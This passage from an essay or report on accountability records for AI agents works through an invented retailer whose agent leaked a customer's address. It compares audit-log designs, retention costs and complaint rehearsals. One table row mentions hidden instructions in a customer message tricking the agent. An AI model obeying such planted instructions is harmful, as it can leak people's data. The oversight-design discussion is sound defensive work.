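| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a harmful action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Strict coding rules partly explain the large numbers in the "Partial" column. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and a feedback form did not count as a way to challenge an action unless the document explained who would review the complaint. An automated word search found a similar pattern, with an average hit rate of 0.49 for terms about actions and traces and 0.11 for terms about checkpoints, repair and appeal. These results describe public documents rather than deployed agents.

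Shi and DiFranzo distinguish a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the authority, the policy, the change that mattered and the responsible party to a procedure for questioning the action and altering its consequences. They warn that better observability can become a substitute for accountability. If the retailer bought a dashboard that replayed every run in detail, its managers might feel that they had dealt with the leak, but the second customer would still have nobody to complain to and no reference number to quote.

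### Two independent records

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate audit record. It argues that developers write logs for use during incidents, at whatever points in the code they choose, and that labelling these logs "for compliance" does not make them evidence. In its design, the component that decides whether an agent may act also writes one signed record per decision. The record contains the whole delegation chain, the policy clauses applied and a report on whether each system enforced the decision.

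Each record also identifies the records before and after it, so an auditor can tell that one is missing even if she can't obtain it. In 1,000 simulated workflows, reconstructions from incomplete sets of records never ruled out an action that had happened.

Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise propose a dedicated recorder with its own format. They leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Engineers often want that reasoning, so an operator with this recorder would probably keep a debugging trace as well.

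With two records, engineers can change their tracing software without damaging the evidence, and few people need access to the accountability record. Cars already have separate recorders for the crash and for who was driving. Investigators can also check separate records against each other, as they did with the message board and transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation.

The drawback is that the records may disagree. Suppose the retailer's trace records the approval at 20.1 seconds and the email at 20.7 seconds. If the approval software keeps its own record with a clock that is two seconds fast, it will record the approval at 22.1 seconds. Anyone who combines that time with the trace will conclude that the email went out 1.4 seconds before the employee approved it, which would breach the retailer's rule. A lawyer for either side could choose the version that helps her client.

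This disagreement is partly useful, because it shows that a clock is wrong. But the retailer would have to maintain two systems, search both for personal data when somebody asks for erasure, and suspend deletion in both when a dispute begins. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* itself objects to keeping separate logs in the network, identity, device and data systems, since none of them records the whole decision.

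I expect two fully independent records to be worth the extra work mainly where outsiders have strong reasons to distrust the operator, or where one wrong entry could send someone to prison.

### One capture with separate views

In this design, the harness records each event once with an identifier, and software then produces a different view of it for each group of readers. Shi and DiFranzo favour such views, tied to the same action identifier and source record so that later explanations stay consistent with the event.

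*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers build the logging along with an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them, and that deployers configure the protection. Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent. The advice on interfaces covers only the agent's users, so a retailer could follow it and still show nothing to the second customer, who never used the agent.

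The technique is established in ordinary software, where programmers call it event sourcing. *ESAA* (2026) applies it to coding agents: the system logs events, including rejected outputs, and derives its current view of the project from them. In one project, the developers cut the number of event types from 15 to five because they could infer some internal steps from the start and end of a task. Nobody could infer the retailer's blocked draft that way, so designers should check which events a forum would need before trimming any to save space.

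If all the views come from a master log that contains everything, that log has the same privacy problem as a single store. The retailer should therefore separate content from structure as it captures them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), the scientific computing platform that asks users for consent, makes a similar separation.

The design's weakness is that every view depends on the same capture. If a faulty approval screen reports clicks that never happened, the engineers' view and the auditor's view will both show an approval, and their agreement may look like confirmation. If the harness never records the approver, no view can show who it was. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* has the same dependence, because it assumes nobody has compromised the component that makes the decisions and writes the records. Signed approvals and regular checks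 against the email provider's count would reduce the risk.

### A specification for the retailer

The figures in this example are invented. The retailer's agent completes 200,000 runs a month, averaging 40 spans each. Each span has 0.6 KB of structure, such as times, identifiers and policy decisions, and 8 KB of content, such as prompts, messages and tool results. That makes 8 million spans a month, with 4.8 GB of structure and 64 GB of content.

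| What the retailer keeps | Calculation | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for a year | 12 × (64 + 4.8) | About 826 GB |
| Structure for a year and 5% of content for 30 days | (12 × 4.8) + (0.05 × 64) | About 61 GB |

Privacy is a better reason than disk space to choose the smaller store. The larger store would contain the text of 2.4 million runs, compared with about 10,000 at any time in the smaller one. Disk space is a poor reason because even 826 GB would fit on a portable drive, though a monitoring service may charge far more than the price of a disk.

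But the smaller store would probably fail the second customer. If she complained within 30 days, the retailer would have a 5% chance of still having the email, and after that it would have no chance. The retailer should therefore also keep an encrypted copy of the full content of consequential actions. These are actions that send something out or change something that matters to a customer, such as emails, refunds and changes of address. The retailer has to choose them in advance, according to which tool the agent uses, because it can't know which email will lead to a complaint.

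Suppose one run in ten includes a consequential action, and five spans in each of those runs hold the relevant content: the customer's request, the files the agent read, any blocked draft, the version shown to the employee and the email as sent. Storing that content adds 20,000 × 5 × 8 KB, or 0.8 GB a month. Keeping it for a year brings the total to about 70 GB, still less than a tenth of the larger store.

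| Dispute | Smaller store | With content of consequential actions |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent open the second customer's file? | Yes, it can settle this | Yes |
| Did an employee approve the email before the agent sent it? | Yes, if the harness records approvals | Yes |
| Did the email contain her address? | Only if the run is in the 5% sample and under 30 days old | Yes |
| Did hidden instructions in a customer's message trick the agent? | Only if the run is in the sample | Usually, because the request is there |
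| Did the agent give a customer the wrong deadline for returns in a chat? | Only if the run is in the sample | No, unless the retailer counts chat replies as consequential |
| Was the agent ruder to some groups of customers last spring? | No | No, because it has emails but few chats |

The retailer may decide to accept the last two gaps. But if customers often rely on what the agent tells them about returns, the retailer should add those replies to the list.

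The same captured events then feed four views.

| View | Who can open it | What it contains | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Engineers working on the agent | Structure of every run, and content and recorded reasoning from the 5% sample | A year for structure, 30 days for content |
| Accountability | Auditors and a few compliance staff | Approvals, blocked attempts, policy versions, delegations and commitments to the text, in a tamper-evident log | Three years |
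| Consequential content | An investigator, with a second person's permission | Encrypted text, with a separate key for each run | A year, or until any dispute ends |
| Affected person | The person concerned, on request | What happened to her data, the reason given for it, and whom to contact | Produced when she asks |

The accountability view needs very little storage, even with its longer retention period. At 1 KB for each of 20,000 consequential actions a month, three years of entries take up 0.72 GB. Keeping encrypted content for a year is harder to justify, because the retailer would end up holding some text from 240,000 runs. It should shorten that period if complaints rarely arrive after six months.

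The harness should also write the accountability entry for an email before sending it, add the result afterwards, and refuse to send the email if the first write fails. Otherwise, as Solozobov notes of his own method, nobody can distinguish evidence the system never produced from evidence lost in a failed write. This will sometimes delay a harmless email, which is acceptable for a parcel enquiry but might not be for an agent that sends medical alerts.

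### Rehearsing a complaint

The retailer can test the design before anyone sues. Someone outside the engineering team randomly picks a consequential action that is at least 31 days old, so that routine deletion has already run. That person gives the action's record and a guide to its fields to a reader who has never worked on the agent, such as an auditor. The reader has two hours and may not ask the engineers for help.

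The table uses seven questions adapted from Shi and DiFranzo, with invented answers for the leaked email.

| Question | What the reader finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the agent permission, and for what? | The support manager's delegation, which covers files linked to an open order | Answered |
| Which action did the harm, and to whom? | The second email, and the second customer's pseudonym | Answered |
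| What connects the request, the rule and the email? | One action identifier, the policy version and the decrypted text | Answered |
| Who could have stopped it, and what did they see? | Employee 17 approved it, but nothing shows how much of the email fitted on her screen | Partly answered |
| What checked the email independently of the agent? | The policy check passed it, with no reason recorded | Partly answered |
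| What can anyone still repair, and who will do it? | Nothing | Not answered |
| How can the second customer challenge it? | A complaints address, but no sign that anyone told her about the leak | Partly answered |

With half marks for partial answers, the record scores 4.5 out of 7, or 64%. That average hides the fact that the record has no answer about repair, which may be what the second customer cares about most. Solozobov avoids this problem by rating a system by its weakest result among the properties that the forum's questions test. The engineers can address the fourth question by adding to the capture, but an extra field won't resolve the sixth, because a manager has to decide who contacts customers after a leak.

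The reader can answer every question and still be wrong if the capture is faulty. For some rehearsals, the retailer should therefore plant test customers among the real ones, so that it knows exactly what happened and can check the reader's answers. This also avoids opening real customers' emails for practice. The retailer should repeat the exercise after it adds a tool or replaces its tracing software.

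### Signs of failure

Some problems will show up between rehearsals:

- Readers can't interpret an entry without calling the engineer who wrote the code.
- The log contains fewer approvals than the email provider's count of messages that needed one.
- A blank field could mean either "not required" or "not recorded".
- Two views give different times for the same action.
- The number of consequential actions drops after a software update, perhaps because a new tool is missing from the list.
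- Engineers paste customers' messages into bug reports because their own view lacks the text they need.
- A legal hold stops deletion in one store while another keeps deleting, or somebody destroys the keys.
- Staff need days to assemble the record of a single action by hand.
- The retailer collects more telemetry every year, but no complaint has ever led it to correct anything.
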